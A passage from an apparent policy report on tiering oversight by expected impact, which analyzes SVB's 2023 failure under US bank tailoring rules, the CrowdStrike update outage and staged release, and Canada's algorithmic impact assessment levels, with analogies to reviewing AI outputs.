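US regulators also sort banks into tiers by expected impact, but they mainly measure a bank's total assets, such as its loans and securities, instead of forecasting the damage its failure would do. They use size as a proxy for that damage because a larger bank usually has more depositors and borrowers who depend on it. The figure appears in the bank's regular financial reports, so there is no estimate to skew, although a bank can deliberately stay small to remain in a lower tier. In March 2023, the government decided that the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) threatened other banks, even though federal rules had put SVB in the least strict category for large banks.

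### What each tier required

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which ordered the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered protection against losses and sudden withdrawals, plans for the bank's own failure, and stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope in a crisis. One purpose, according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, was to reduce the impact of a large bank's failure on US financial stability.

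A 2018 law raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply the standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019, the Fed adopted its "tailoring rule", which sorted large banks into four categories. The Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that a bank's size determined its category unless other measures put it in a stricter one. These included its foreign activity and its short-term wholesale funding (money from large institutions that may withdraw it quickly). Randal Quarles, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued that "the character of regulation should match the character of a firm" (quoted by the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank). SVB was placed in Category IV, which got the most relief.

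Size also determined who supervised a bank. The Fed had separate groups for banks with less than $10 billion in assets, between $10 billion and $100 billion, and more than $100 billion. A fourth group, the only one under the strictest supervision, covered the eight global systemically important banks, whose failure could do the most damage. About eight people supervised SVB while it was in the second group, and 20 after it moved to the third.

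### The run of March 2023

SVB had about $212 billion in assets when it failed. It served mainly technology and life sciences companies and had invested their deposits largely in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation normally insures deposits only up to $250,000, and 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026).

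On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling securities and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10. The Federal Reserve puts the two amounts together at roughly 85% of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days, so SVB's customers withdrew money more than 30 times as fast. California's regulator closed SVB on March 10.

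By law, the FDIC must usually deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which can leave uninsured depositors with losses. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2023) describes an exception for systemic risk with five legal conditions. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen invoked the exception on March 12, after the Fed and FDIC boards recommended it and she consulted the president. Officials feared that uninsured depositors would also run from other banks.

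In a 2023 joint statement, the Treasury, Fed, and FDIC promised SVB's depositors access to all their money the next morning and announced a similar exception for Signature Bank in New York. The Fed also offered emergency loans to every eligible bank. Banks would cover the insurance fund's losses through a special charge, according to Mondaq's *Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC Take Actions to Protect Bank Depositors*.

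Michael Barr, who led the Fed's review as its vice chair for supervision, wrote that the failure "posed systemic consequences not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework", as Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports. This is a judgment about what might have happened, since the government protected the depositors and nobody knows how far the runs would have spread otherwise. There is also no agreed test for systemic risk, because the Dodd-Frank Act never defines it, as Kupiec (2023) pointed out in Senate testimony. But if officials were right about the danger, SVB's impact was much larger than its tier implied.

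### Whether the threshold was too high

One explanation is that Congress and the Fed set the size threshold in the wrong place. The Fed's review compared the rules that applied to SVB on March 1, 2023, with those it would have faced without the 2018 and 2019 changes.

| Requirement | Rules in force | Without the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum liquid assets for 30 days of stress | None | Full requirement |
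| Bank's own test of its liquidity | Quarterly | Monthly |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2024 | 2020 |
| Stress tests by the bank itself | None | Twice a year |
| Unrealized losses on securities available for sale | Bank could leave them out of its capital | Bank had to count them |

Under the old rules, SVB would have been about $14 billion short of the required liquid assets in February 2023. That is a tenth of the $140 billion that customers had withdrawn or were about to withdraw, so the extra assets alone would not have saved the bank. Counting the unrealized losses would have cut its capital by $1.9 billion at the end of 2022, which might have forced SVB to raise money earlier, when its customers were less nervous. The Federal Reserve concludes that tougher requirements would probably have made SVB more resilient but "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

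A lower size threshold would not have applied all of these requirements to SVB. Before the changes, the full liquidity requirement and the rule on unrealized losses applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB was too small to meet the first test but had met the second since 2020. The Fed's review does not list foreign exposure among the causes of the run, so the old rules would have covered SVB partly by luck. It also notes that SVB might have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid those rules.

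Some of the lifted rules had little to do with SVB's weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* gives the example of a limit on a bank's exposure to any single business. The Fed had exempted Category IV banks from that limit, but it would not have restricted SVB's dependence on a single industry.

### Growth that outran the tiers

SVB grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021 without facing heightened standards. It joined the Fed's group for large banks in February 2021, but the new rules phased in slowly. The first liquidity requirements for its category took effect in the third quarter of 2022, and its first stress test by the Fed would have come a year after it failed.

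Several of the rules measure a bank's size by its average assets over the last four quarters, which adds to the delay. SVB grew by about $17.5 billion a quarter. At that pace, the average is about $26 billion below the latest figure.

SVB's rating also came from the lower tier. As a smaller bank, it had received limited liquidity reviews and a "strong" liquidity rating, so its new supervisors started from the view that it was well managed. In November 2021, they found basic weaknesses in how SVB managed its liquidity, but some questioned whether they could reasonably change a satisfactory rating issued only that July.

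A crude forecast of SVB's size would have been more useful than an exact measurement, because extending its growth by a year could have shown that it would soon need large-bank supervision. The Fed's supervisors did not want to appear to apply large-bank standards early, because policymakers had told them to reduce the burden on smaller banks. If an AI company set its level of review by last year's user numbers, its review could similarly lag behind its growth.

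### Problems that supervisors found but did not fix

Supervisors scrutinized SVB more closely after it moved into a higher tier, and they found problems. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. It had repeatedly failed its own liquidity tests, and its managers responded in part by switching to less cautious assumptions. Supervisors still rated its liquidity satisfactory in August 2022. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and SVB failed before they delivered it.

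In the decision rule for a gate, these failures lower the probability that review catches a bad output. A reviewer who notices a problem prevents harm only if somebody then stops or changes the output. A better estimate of SVB's impact would have helped little if its supervisors had still acted as slowly.

The main dispute is whether the 2018 and 2019 changes caused this slowness. The Fed's review blamed them in part, along with a policy shift that required supervisors to gather more evidence before acting. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, rejects this, saying the tailoring mandate did not cause the delays and noting that Quarles had left that post in October 2021. In September 2026, she presented initial findings from Starling, a consulting firm the Fed had hired to review the failure again. Once reports that Starling found staff knew or should have known about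 SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022, but examiners felt personally safer doing nothing than making a mistake.

Even if this is correct, it is only a partial answer. Supervisors might have been just as slow under the old rules, but SVB would have had to hold more liquid assets and count its losses, and those requirements depend less on an examiner's courage. When Quarles left also matters little, because the 2019 rule was still in force when SVB failed.

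Neither review is conclusive. The Fed did not publish Starling's full report. The initial findings assess three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell (2026) in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports that some analysts worried about the firm's independence. Fed staff wrote the 2023 review in about six weeks, and the Federal Reserve (2023) cautioned that they had the benefit of hindsight. Bowman complained in a June 2023 speech, published by the Federal Reserve (2023), that other board members had no chance to contribute to the review. A 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website replies that the Fed's inspector general also faulted the 2019 rule.

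American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* emphasizes inflation and the Fed's interest rate increases. Both help explain when SVB failed, but they affected every bank, so they don't explain why SVB was so exposed.

### What regulators have changed since

The Fed's recent changes mostly address how supervisors behave. In October 2025, it published principles that direct supervisors to focus on material financial risks and to require banks to fix those risks early. After Starling's findings, it told examination teams to report monthly on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. It is also cutting its supervision division by about 30%, which could leave fewer people to follow up.

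The size thresholds are likely to rise. Berry (2026) reported in October that the Fed plans to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply (*Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). American Express and Deutsche Bank's US business are among those that could benefit most, according to Walker (2026) (*Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*). On December 1, Bowman told Congress that the Fed was preparing a proposal to update the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations and adjust them every five years (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

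Bowman reasons that inflation and growth make fixed thresholds stricter over time, as they do with the $100 million threshold for regulations. But adjusting a threshold for growth does not make size a better measure of impact. Appel (2026) opposes Bowman in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, arguing that decisions by the Fed's board made SVB's failure possible.

### Impact that depends on how others react

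Two banks with $212 billion in assets can differ greatly in how easily they fail. If the FDIC insures nearly all of a bank's deposits, its customers have little reason to rush to withdraw their money when they hear bad news. Most of SVB's deposits were uninsured, which gave its customers a strong reason to withdraw quickly. Many of them also belonged to the same network of technology companies and investors, so they tended to withdraw together.

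Regulators could add measures of this kind, but they would have to choose them carefully. One ratio that supervisors commonly used for banks of SVB's earlier size made its deposits look stable because it did not separate out large uninsured accounts. The measure of wholesale funding did better, since SVB passed the $50 billion threshold in December 2022, which triggered a reduced liquidity requirement. However, the requirement would not have applied until the fourth quarter of 2023, and the Fed estimates that SVB would have met it anyway.

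A bank that monitors public posts for a reaction may learn of the danger too late. The Fed said in its 2023 review that social media had fueled the run, and ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that California's regulator would require banks to consider the risk from viral posts. But an analysis commissioned by Starling found that 96% of the social media activity related to the run came after SVB's failure was inevitable.

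The damage also depended on the condition of other banks. Suppose eleven similar banks each have 100,000 uninsured depositors. If one bank's failure gives each of the others a 1% chance of failing, the expected number of depositors affected is 110,000. If the other banks are weak and the chance is 50%, the expected number is 600,000, even though the first bank's assets are the same.

The impact of an AI output can also depend on when it is released. A chatbot's false claim that a bank is about to fail might reach a few hundred people in a calm week and do little harm. In the week of March 6, 2023, the same claim could have led some of them to withdraw their money and warn others. To estimate its impact, an operator would need to know how nervous depositors were and how many other banks were vulnerable that week. Neither the output nor a tier assigned months earlier would include that information.

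## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike could count the machines that would receive the file before sending it, whereas nobody could have predicted how far the run on Silicon Valley Bank would spread. Even so, the company tested the file less than it tested new versions of its software, which it released gradually.

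### Two kinds of update

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. The program that runs on each laptop, desktop or server is called the *sensor*. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, testified that its customers include 298 of the Fortune 500 companies and 43 US states (Meyers, 2024, *Testimony of Adam Meyers*).

Part of the sensor runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor everything the machine does and attackers can't easily disable it. But an error in kernel code can crash the whole machine, because that code can't fail and restart like an ordinary program, as Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains.

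According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company put new versions of the sensor through automated and manual tests, installed them on its own computers, gave them to early adopters, and then offered them to all customers. Customers could keep some machines one or two versions behind.

CrowdStrike also sent small content files with rules for spotting new kinds of attack. A program called the Content Validator checked each new rule, and the file then went to all customers "in one session", as Meyers testified at a September 2024 hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). The company sent 10 to 12 of these updates a day. Customers could not delay them, even on machines where they had chosen an older version of the sensor.

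### The missing value

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a sensor version released in February 2024, which introduced a new type of rule. Rules of this type had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

The tests did not reveal this because they used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The first four rules of this type that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there and worked normally. On July 19, the company sent two more, one of which required a specific match in that field. The validator passed this rule because it was also designed for 21 values. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list in memory, and Windows crashed.

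CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Machines that were offline during that time were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux computers. The withdrawal did not repair machines that had already crashed. At first, someone had to restart each one by hand and delete the file. CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on July 22, and about 99% of Windows sensors were back online a week later.

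Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. It attributes the wider disruption to the many CrowdStrike customers that run critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals canceled surgeries and some 911 systems failed. At a congressional hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that the outage cost $5.4 billion.

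### From machines to people

Another member of Congress told Meyers that "8 million people may have gotten impacted", apparently treating the number of devices as a number of people, though there is no fixed ratio between the two.

Suppose the update crashes 1,000 machines at a hospital, and the 1,500 employees who share them can't work normally. The hospital uses paper records to treat 300 of that day's 600 expected patients on time. The other 300 have to wait or go home, so the update affects 1,800 people. Another 40,000 patients can't open their records online, but most of them never try. Including them raises the estimate to about 42,000. Either estimate requires knowing what the machines do, who depends on them, how many people depend on more than one, and how well the hospital copes without them.

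CrowdStrike would have known little of this about most customers, and even afterward the information is hard to find. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans to look for hospital systems that had stopped responding, and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. It classified 239 of the 1,098 affected services as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. More than half of the affected services were irrelevant to patient care or impossible to identify.

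The scans can't show what caused an outage, but the timing is strong evidence that the update was responsible. One type of scan normally found about six outages a day and found 128 on July 19. The study counts hospitals and services but does not estimate how many patients were affected. The researchers note that no public health system monitors failures of this kind.

The effect also depended on how quickly each customer recovered. Delta Air Lines canceled 7,000 flights over five days and expected to lose about $550 million, according to Fox Business' *Delta estimates CrowdStrike outage cost airline $380M in revenue*. At an assumed 150 passengers per flight, the cancellations affected about a million people. The outage hit Delta much harder than its rivals (Rogelberg, 2024, *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say*). A forecast based on the number of machines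 at each airline could easily have missed this difference.

A gate would have needed only a rough forecast, just as a rough cost estimate is enough to classify a regulation that far exceeds $100 million. An update that could crash 8.5 million machines would meet the earlier threshold of 1,000 people unless it affected fewer than one person for every 8,500 machines.

### Checking by type of file

CrowdStrike instead based its checks on the type of update. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company had not treated content files as code because they were "strictly configuration information". This assigns an impact tier by how likely an item is to be bad, which has some logic, since a file that only fills in the fields of a tested program seems less likely to cause trouble than a new program. But such a file can still make the program do something nobody has tested,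 as the file of July 19 did.

CrowdStrike also set the tier without considering how many customers an update would reach at once. A new version of the sensor might have crashed some of the company's own computers before any customer had it, while a content file went to every customer at the same time. The company therefore tested content files the least, even though they could do the most damage in their first hour.

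The decision rule gives a rough idea of how much testing would have been worthwhile. Meyers testified that the validator had been in use for over a decade without this problem, to his knowledge. If CrowdStrike sent 11 updates a day for ten years, about one update in 40,000 caused a disaster. Dividing the $5.4 billion loss by 40,000 gives $135,000, so a test that reliably caught such faults would have been worth up to that much per update. An estimate based on a single disaster could be far off, but even a tenth of that sum would pay for a lot of automated testing. Much of the loss fell on customers such as Delta, so a company that considered only its own costs would test too little.

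Knowing a file's reach would not have helped CrowdStrike pick out the faulty one, because the other content files went to much the same customers. A rule that held files back based on reach would have held back all of them or none. In a case like this, an operator can use reach to decide how carefully to check everything sent through a channel, but not which item to check.

For software, the probability that review catches a bad item can rise from close to zero to close to one if someone runs the item instead of only reading it. A person who read the faulty rule would probably have approved it, because it was valid by the published definition and the mistake was in the sensor. Loading the file on a few ordinary Windows machines would very likely have crashed them within minutes.

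The industry already knew of the danger. Swalwell pointed out that a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, had crashed computers in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates in stages and built a way to restore machines to a working state automatically.

### Releasing to 1% first

In a *staged release*, a company sends an update to a small group of machines first and continues only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike could have sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines and waited an hour before sending it to the rest. If someone had noticed the crashes within that hour and stopped the release, only 85,000 machines would have crashed. A staged release limits reach without requiring a forecast, as does a cap on a doubtful post's views.

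The benefit of a staged release depends on how quickly someone notices the fault. Suppose the company sends the file to 0.1% of machines at first, 1% after one hour, 10% after two and all of them after three.

| Time until someone stops the release | Machines hit in a full release | Machines hit in a staged release |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8,500,000 | 8,500 |
| 90 minutes | 8,500,000 | 85,000 |
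| 150 minutes | 8,500,000 | 850,000 |
| 4 hours | 8,500,000 | 8,500,000 |

A crash is easy to notice, and CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. A fault that only stopped the sensor from detecting one kind of attack might go unnoticed for weeks, and these stages would then make no difference.

The company also has to watch the first group separately. CrowdStrike reports that the number of connected sensors typically varies by about 1% from week to week. If 1% of machines crashed, the drop in the overall total could look like ordinary weekly variation.

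The first group also has to include the common kinds of machine, or a fault that affects only hospital computers, for example, will go unnoticed until the last stage. Ideally, few people would depend on the machines in this group, because a crash on a spare laptop reveals the same fault as a crash on an emergency dispatcher's computer and does much less harm.

### The cost of waiting

CrowdStrike sent files to everyone at once for speed. Meyers testified that threats sometimes change "minute by minute", and a machine that has not received the latest file may not recognize the newest attack. His written testimony contains no estimate of how many attacks would succeed because of an hour's delay.

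In the 1% example, waiting an hour protects about 8.4 million machines from a faulty file. If one file in 40,000 is that bad, the wait prevents an average of 210 crashes per file. If a break-in does as much harm as a crash, the wait is worthwhile unless attackers would break into more than 210 extra machines during that hour. If a break-in does ten times as much harm, the limit drops to 21.

Some files might pass that limit, such as one that blocks an attack already spreading from company to company. The file of July 19 probably did not, because CrowdStrike said its purpose was to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and a few hours' delay would probably have done little harm. A company could use a faster schedule for the few files that block an attack in progress and still run each one on its own machines first.

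### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It now tests every new rule before release, instead of relying mainly on tests of the rule's type. It sends content files first to its own machines, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers, who know what each of their machines does, can put test machines in the early group, make critical machines wait longer, or refuse the files.

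Customers who wait rely on others to receive updates first, and they lack the newest protection in the meantime. Meyers said CrowdStrike can't override their choice, even in an emergency. The new process does not seem to have reduced the number of updates. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports that the company was still sending 10 to 12 a day.

Some committee members asked whether security companies should move more of their software out of the kernel, so that an error would crash one program instead of the whole machine. In the decision rule, moving software out of the kernel reduces the harm per machine, while staged release reduces the number of machines affected. Meyers defended the use of the kernel, partly because attackers try to disable security software from there. David Weston, who runs Windows security at Microsoft, told SecurityWeek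 that safe deployment practices are the best tool for preventing outages and that the kernel is a much smaller part of the problem. Microsoft can enforce these practices by refusing to approve a company's kernel software. CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* reports that security companies in a Microsoft program have been improving their deployment practices.

### AI outputs with a known audience

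An AI system's output resembles the CrowdStrike file when someone sends it to a list of recipients. The closest match is code that an AI system writes for an automatic update. The company sending the update can count the machines, run the code on a few of them and release it in stages. Code published in a shared library is similar if the library's host records which programs use it, although developers may also copy the code into programs missing from those records.

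A mass email also has a known audience, and an operator can send it to 1% of the list first. But a false statement doesn't cause a crash, so the operator would have to wait for one of the first 2,000 subscribers to notice the error and write back, and couldn't withdraw the copies already sent. Reading the output beforehand is therefore more important for an email than for code, and it takes only a few minutes, even if the email may go to 200,000 people.

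The method does not work for a chatbot's answer that a user may post online, or for ten lines of code from a coding assistant that the developer has not yet used, because neither has a list of recipients to count.

Operators who sort AI actions by type could repeat CrowdStrike's mistake. A company might require approval when an agent changes code but let it edit settings freely, including the standard instructions for a customer service chatbot that 3 million people use. The company would treat an edit to one sentence of those instructions as minor, although it could have looked up the number of users before the agent made the change.

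## Canada's impact levels for automated government decisions

CrowdStrike decided for itself how much to test each type of file, whereas Canada's federal government has written rules for this kind of choice. Before a department uses software to help decide who can enter the country or receive a benefit, officials fill in a questionnaire about the system. The score from their answers puts the system in one of four impact levels. At the top two levels, a person must make every final decision.

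The rules are in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments. The directive has applied to new systems since April 2020 and covers administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives examples such as hiring a public servant, approving a drug for sale and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The directive also covers systems that only support a decision, for instance by scoring applicants or flagging unusual cases for an officer.

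### From answers to a level

The department that wants to use a system also scores it. A senior official, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, is responsible for the assessment. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before the system goes into use, and it publishes the second version.

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026).

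| Subject | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, such as public scrutiny and legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The data questions, which cover topics such as personal information and security classification, can add slightly more points than the impact questions. The score therefore partly measures how sensitive and complicated the data is.

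Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask how the department will reduce the risks. They cover measures such as consulting the people affected, testing data for bias, logging the cases where officers overrule the system, and letting clients challenge a decision. If R is the number of risk points and M the number of mitigation points, the final score S is

S = R, if M is below 80% of its maximum,

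S = 0.85 × R, if M is 80% of its maximum or more.

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction, while one with 62 gets the full 15%. The level then depends on S as a percentage of 169. The descriptions and requirements below come from the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Must a person make the final decision? | Who must approve the system |
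|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | No | No one specified |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | No | No one specified |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Yes | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | Yes | The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers |

At least one qualified expert must review the system at levels II and III, and at least two must review it at level IV. At levels III and IV, the department must also explain its reasons to any client who is denied a benefit or service.

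The government amended the directive on June 24, 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists improvements including more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. In its 2024 proposals, the Secretariat had suggested that assistant deputy ministers approve systems at levels I and II and that staff be able to override those systems' decisions, but it had not suggested changing who makes the final decision at levels III and IV. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper from November, still describes the rule on who makes that final decision as mandatory, although it cites the 2023 text.

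The mitigation credit can determine whether a person makes the decisions at all. Suppose a system has 95 risk points, 56% of the maximum, which puts it at level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to about 81, or 48%, so it drops to level II and can decide cases by itself. With 61, it would stay at level III, and an officer would have to make every decision. Some credit is reasonable, because a good appeals process makes mistakes easier to undo and so reduces the harm per person. But one mitigation point out of 77 is too small a difference to justify such a large change in oversight.

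### An employment insurance system at level I

One published assessment covers a machine learning system for managing work on employment insurance claims. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, and active claims get priority. Under capabilities, the department chose "content generation", which includes sorting cases as well as producing content. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the system 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points.

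Under the current scoring, 29 points is 38% of the mitigation maximum, which is too low to reduce the risk score of 30. That score is 18% of the risk maximum, which puts the system at level I. The department may have used an earlier version of the questionnaire with different maximums, but the published level is also I. At that level, the directive did not require expert review, notice to clients, or a final decision by a person.

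The system would need more than 50 additional risk points to reach level III. More mitigation would not have lowered its level, which was already the lowest, so a department in this position needs another reason to improve its safeguards.

### How the number of people enters the score

In the 2025 questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments report what proportion of clients they will apply a system to, with answers ranging from "0 to 25%" to "100%". No question covers the number of clients the system will affect.

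The proportion of cases a system handles can be a poor guide to how many people it affects. Suppose one system handles all 400 applications for a rare fishing license, while a trial of another handles claims from a quarter of the 4 million people who claim a benefit. The license system falls in the highest band and the benefit system in the lowest, although the benefit system affects 2,500 times as many people.

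The question may not be meant to measure scale. If the department will apply the system to only some clients, a follow-up question is whether being left out could harm anyone. That could happen if the system approves simple applications quickly and everyone else waits longer. The only question that refers directly to numbers of people is whether the project will have major impacts on staff, "either in terms of their numbers or their roles".

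Reversibility and duration each have a question with four possible answers, and both also appear in the definitions of the levels. Other questions ask the department to rate the impact on rights, on equality and privacy, on health and on economic interests, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". The questionnaire doesn't show how many points each answer is worth, but the 20 impact questions are worth 2.6 points each on average, so the question about proportion probably changes a system's score by only one or two percentage points.

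The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests that departments review an assessment more often if the system affects many clients or handles a high volume of cases, but a large number of clients does not raise the impact level.

### When the number should matter

Leaving out the number of clients makes sense for one of the directive's requirements, the one on when an officer must make the decision. An administrative decision usually concerns one person or household, so its reach is close to one, and whether an officer should make it depends on the other terms of the decision rule.

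Suppose an officer's work on each decision costs $20 and prevents an average of $30 of harm. Unless a large caseload causes approval fatigue, the work is worthwhile whether the program has ten clients or 10 million, because the cost and the benefit both grow with the number of decisions. If the work prevents only $10 of harm per decision, it is not worthwhile at any program size.

The department pays only once for an expert review of the whole system. If the review costs $50,000 and prevents an average of $1 of harm per client, it is worthwhile for any system with more than 50,000 clients. But the directive uses the same impact level to decide on both kinds of check. A low-stakes system with 10 million clients can therefore go into use without an expert review, while a higher-stakes system with 200 clients needs one.

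The government could fix this by keeping the current score for the rule on final decisions and adding the number of clients when it decides on one-time checks. Departments could often estimate that number from the previous year's applications, which is much easier than forecasting how far a post will spread.

### Whether departments score themselves accurately

A department that wants to avoid level III's requirements has a reason to understate the impact in its answers, much as a US agency does near the $100 million threshold. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticized the questionnaire for asking seemingly subjective yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of a decision are very high, with no room to elaborate. The 2025 version has more space for explanations, and a department that rates the impact on rights as moderate, for example, must now explain that rating. Outsiders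 can therefore challenge the reasoning, but the department still chooses the rating.

The Secretariat also tells officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. The decision rule for a gate would instead use an average over the possible answers. If officials think the effects of a decision are equally likely to be reversible or irreversible, the average would fall halfway between the two scores. Under the Secretariat's instructions, the system could get the same points as one whose effects are certainly reversible. So a department that investigates a risk it is unsure about can only raise its score on that question or leave it unchanged.

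The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has given conflicting accounts of who monitors departments' compliance with the directive. Its 2026 page on the tool says the office of Canada's chief information officer oversees compliance. But its *Quatrième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décision automatisée* (2025), a summary of consultations with 50 institutions, says the chief information officer has no power to monitor compliance and the head of each department is responsible for it.

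The Secretariat had proposed that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance, and that the government publish a yearly summary of these reports. It dropped both ideas after the consultations. Some participants agreed that more accountability was needed but argued that publishing summaries would not improve compliance. Others asked for an independent regulator, which the Secretariat left for a later, broader policy update. It did adopt a smaller change that requires departments to approve their assessments as well as review and update them.

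The Secretariat also put off an evaluation of the scoring. Without one, nobody can say whether systems at level III do more harm per decision than systems at level I. Departments could provide some evidence by recording how often officers overrule each system and how often clients win appeals. If clients often won appeals about serious harm from level I systems, the questionnaire would be missing something important.

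Such a test would have to allow for changes in the questionnaire. In 2024, it had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions; it now has 65 and 41. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the government has also revised the scoring formula over time, and that the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress. Two systems at the same level may therefore have been scored under different rules.

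### How many systems have a published assessment

In April 2024, the public register of assessments had 18 entries, while a database compiled by researchers listed hundreds of government uses of AI, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. Many of those uses may not have needed an assessment, since some tools, such as those that transcribe meetings, make no decisions about anyone's rights or benefits.

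The government published a broader AI Register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 409 systems in it and found that departments use 86% of them internally. Internal systems can also need an assessment, because the directive has covered internal services since 2023. For example, a system that helps decide whom to hire would need one. The fields that the paper describes include each system's purpose, developer and data sources but not its impact level, so the register does not show how many systems are at each of the four levels.

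Das and colleagues also found that the register contains little information about the judgment and training of the people who operate these systems. Those details matter most at levels III and IV, where the directive requires a person to make the final decision. If officers approve recommendations without checking them, the department may comply with the rule while the software effectively decides. Publishing the rejection rates and decision times that IMDA suggests tracking would help outsiders notice this.

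### Laws that count people

Some laws impose stricter rules on companies based on how many people use their services. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These duties include a yearly assessment of the risks the service poses to society. Companies measure and publish their own user numbers rather than forecasting them. The numbers show the size of a service, not the reach of each post. A post on a platform with 40 million users can reach more people than most posts on a platform with 100 million.

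The EU AI Act lists the number of registered users among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk. Under the Act, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market. These counts are unavailable until a model has users. The Act's main numerical threshold is for the amount of computation used to train the model, which a developer can estimate before release.

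California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires a forecast. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines partly as foreseeable and material risks that a frontier AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The number of people killed or seriously injured is a much closer measure of harm than the number of users. But the threshold applies to an entire incident, which might involve thousands of separate outputs and actions.

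None of these laws sets a threshold for how many people one output can reach. The Digital Services Act applies its count to a service, the AI Act to a model, and SB 53 to an incident.

### Rating a system and rating an output

Canada's directive likewise gives one impact level to a whole system, and every decision the system makes gets the same treatment. Assessing the system once saves a great deal of work. If an assessment costs $50,000 and the system makes 100,000 decisions, it costs 50 cents per decision. Officials also have time to consult lawyers and the people affected, which they could not do for each case.

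The drawback is that one level covers cases that can differ widely. A rejected work permit may delay a summer job for one applicant but force another to give up a career and leave the country. A level II system can reject both without an officer, while level III requires an officer to decide both cases, along with thousands of routine approvals that nobody would dispute. A department could instead let the system grant simple applications and send every proposed rejection to an officer, much as Dayos sorted its IT requests by type.

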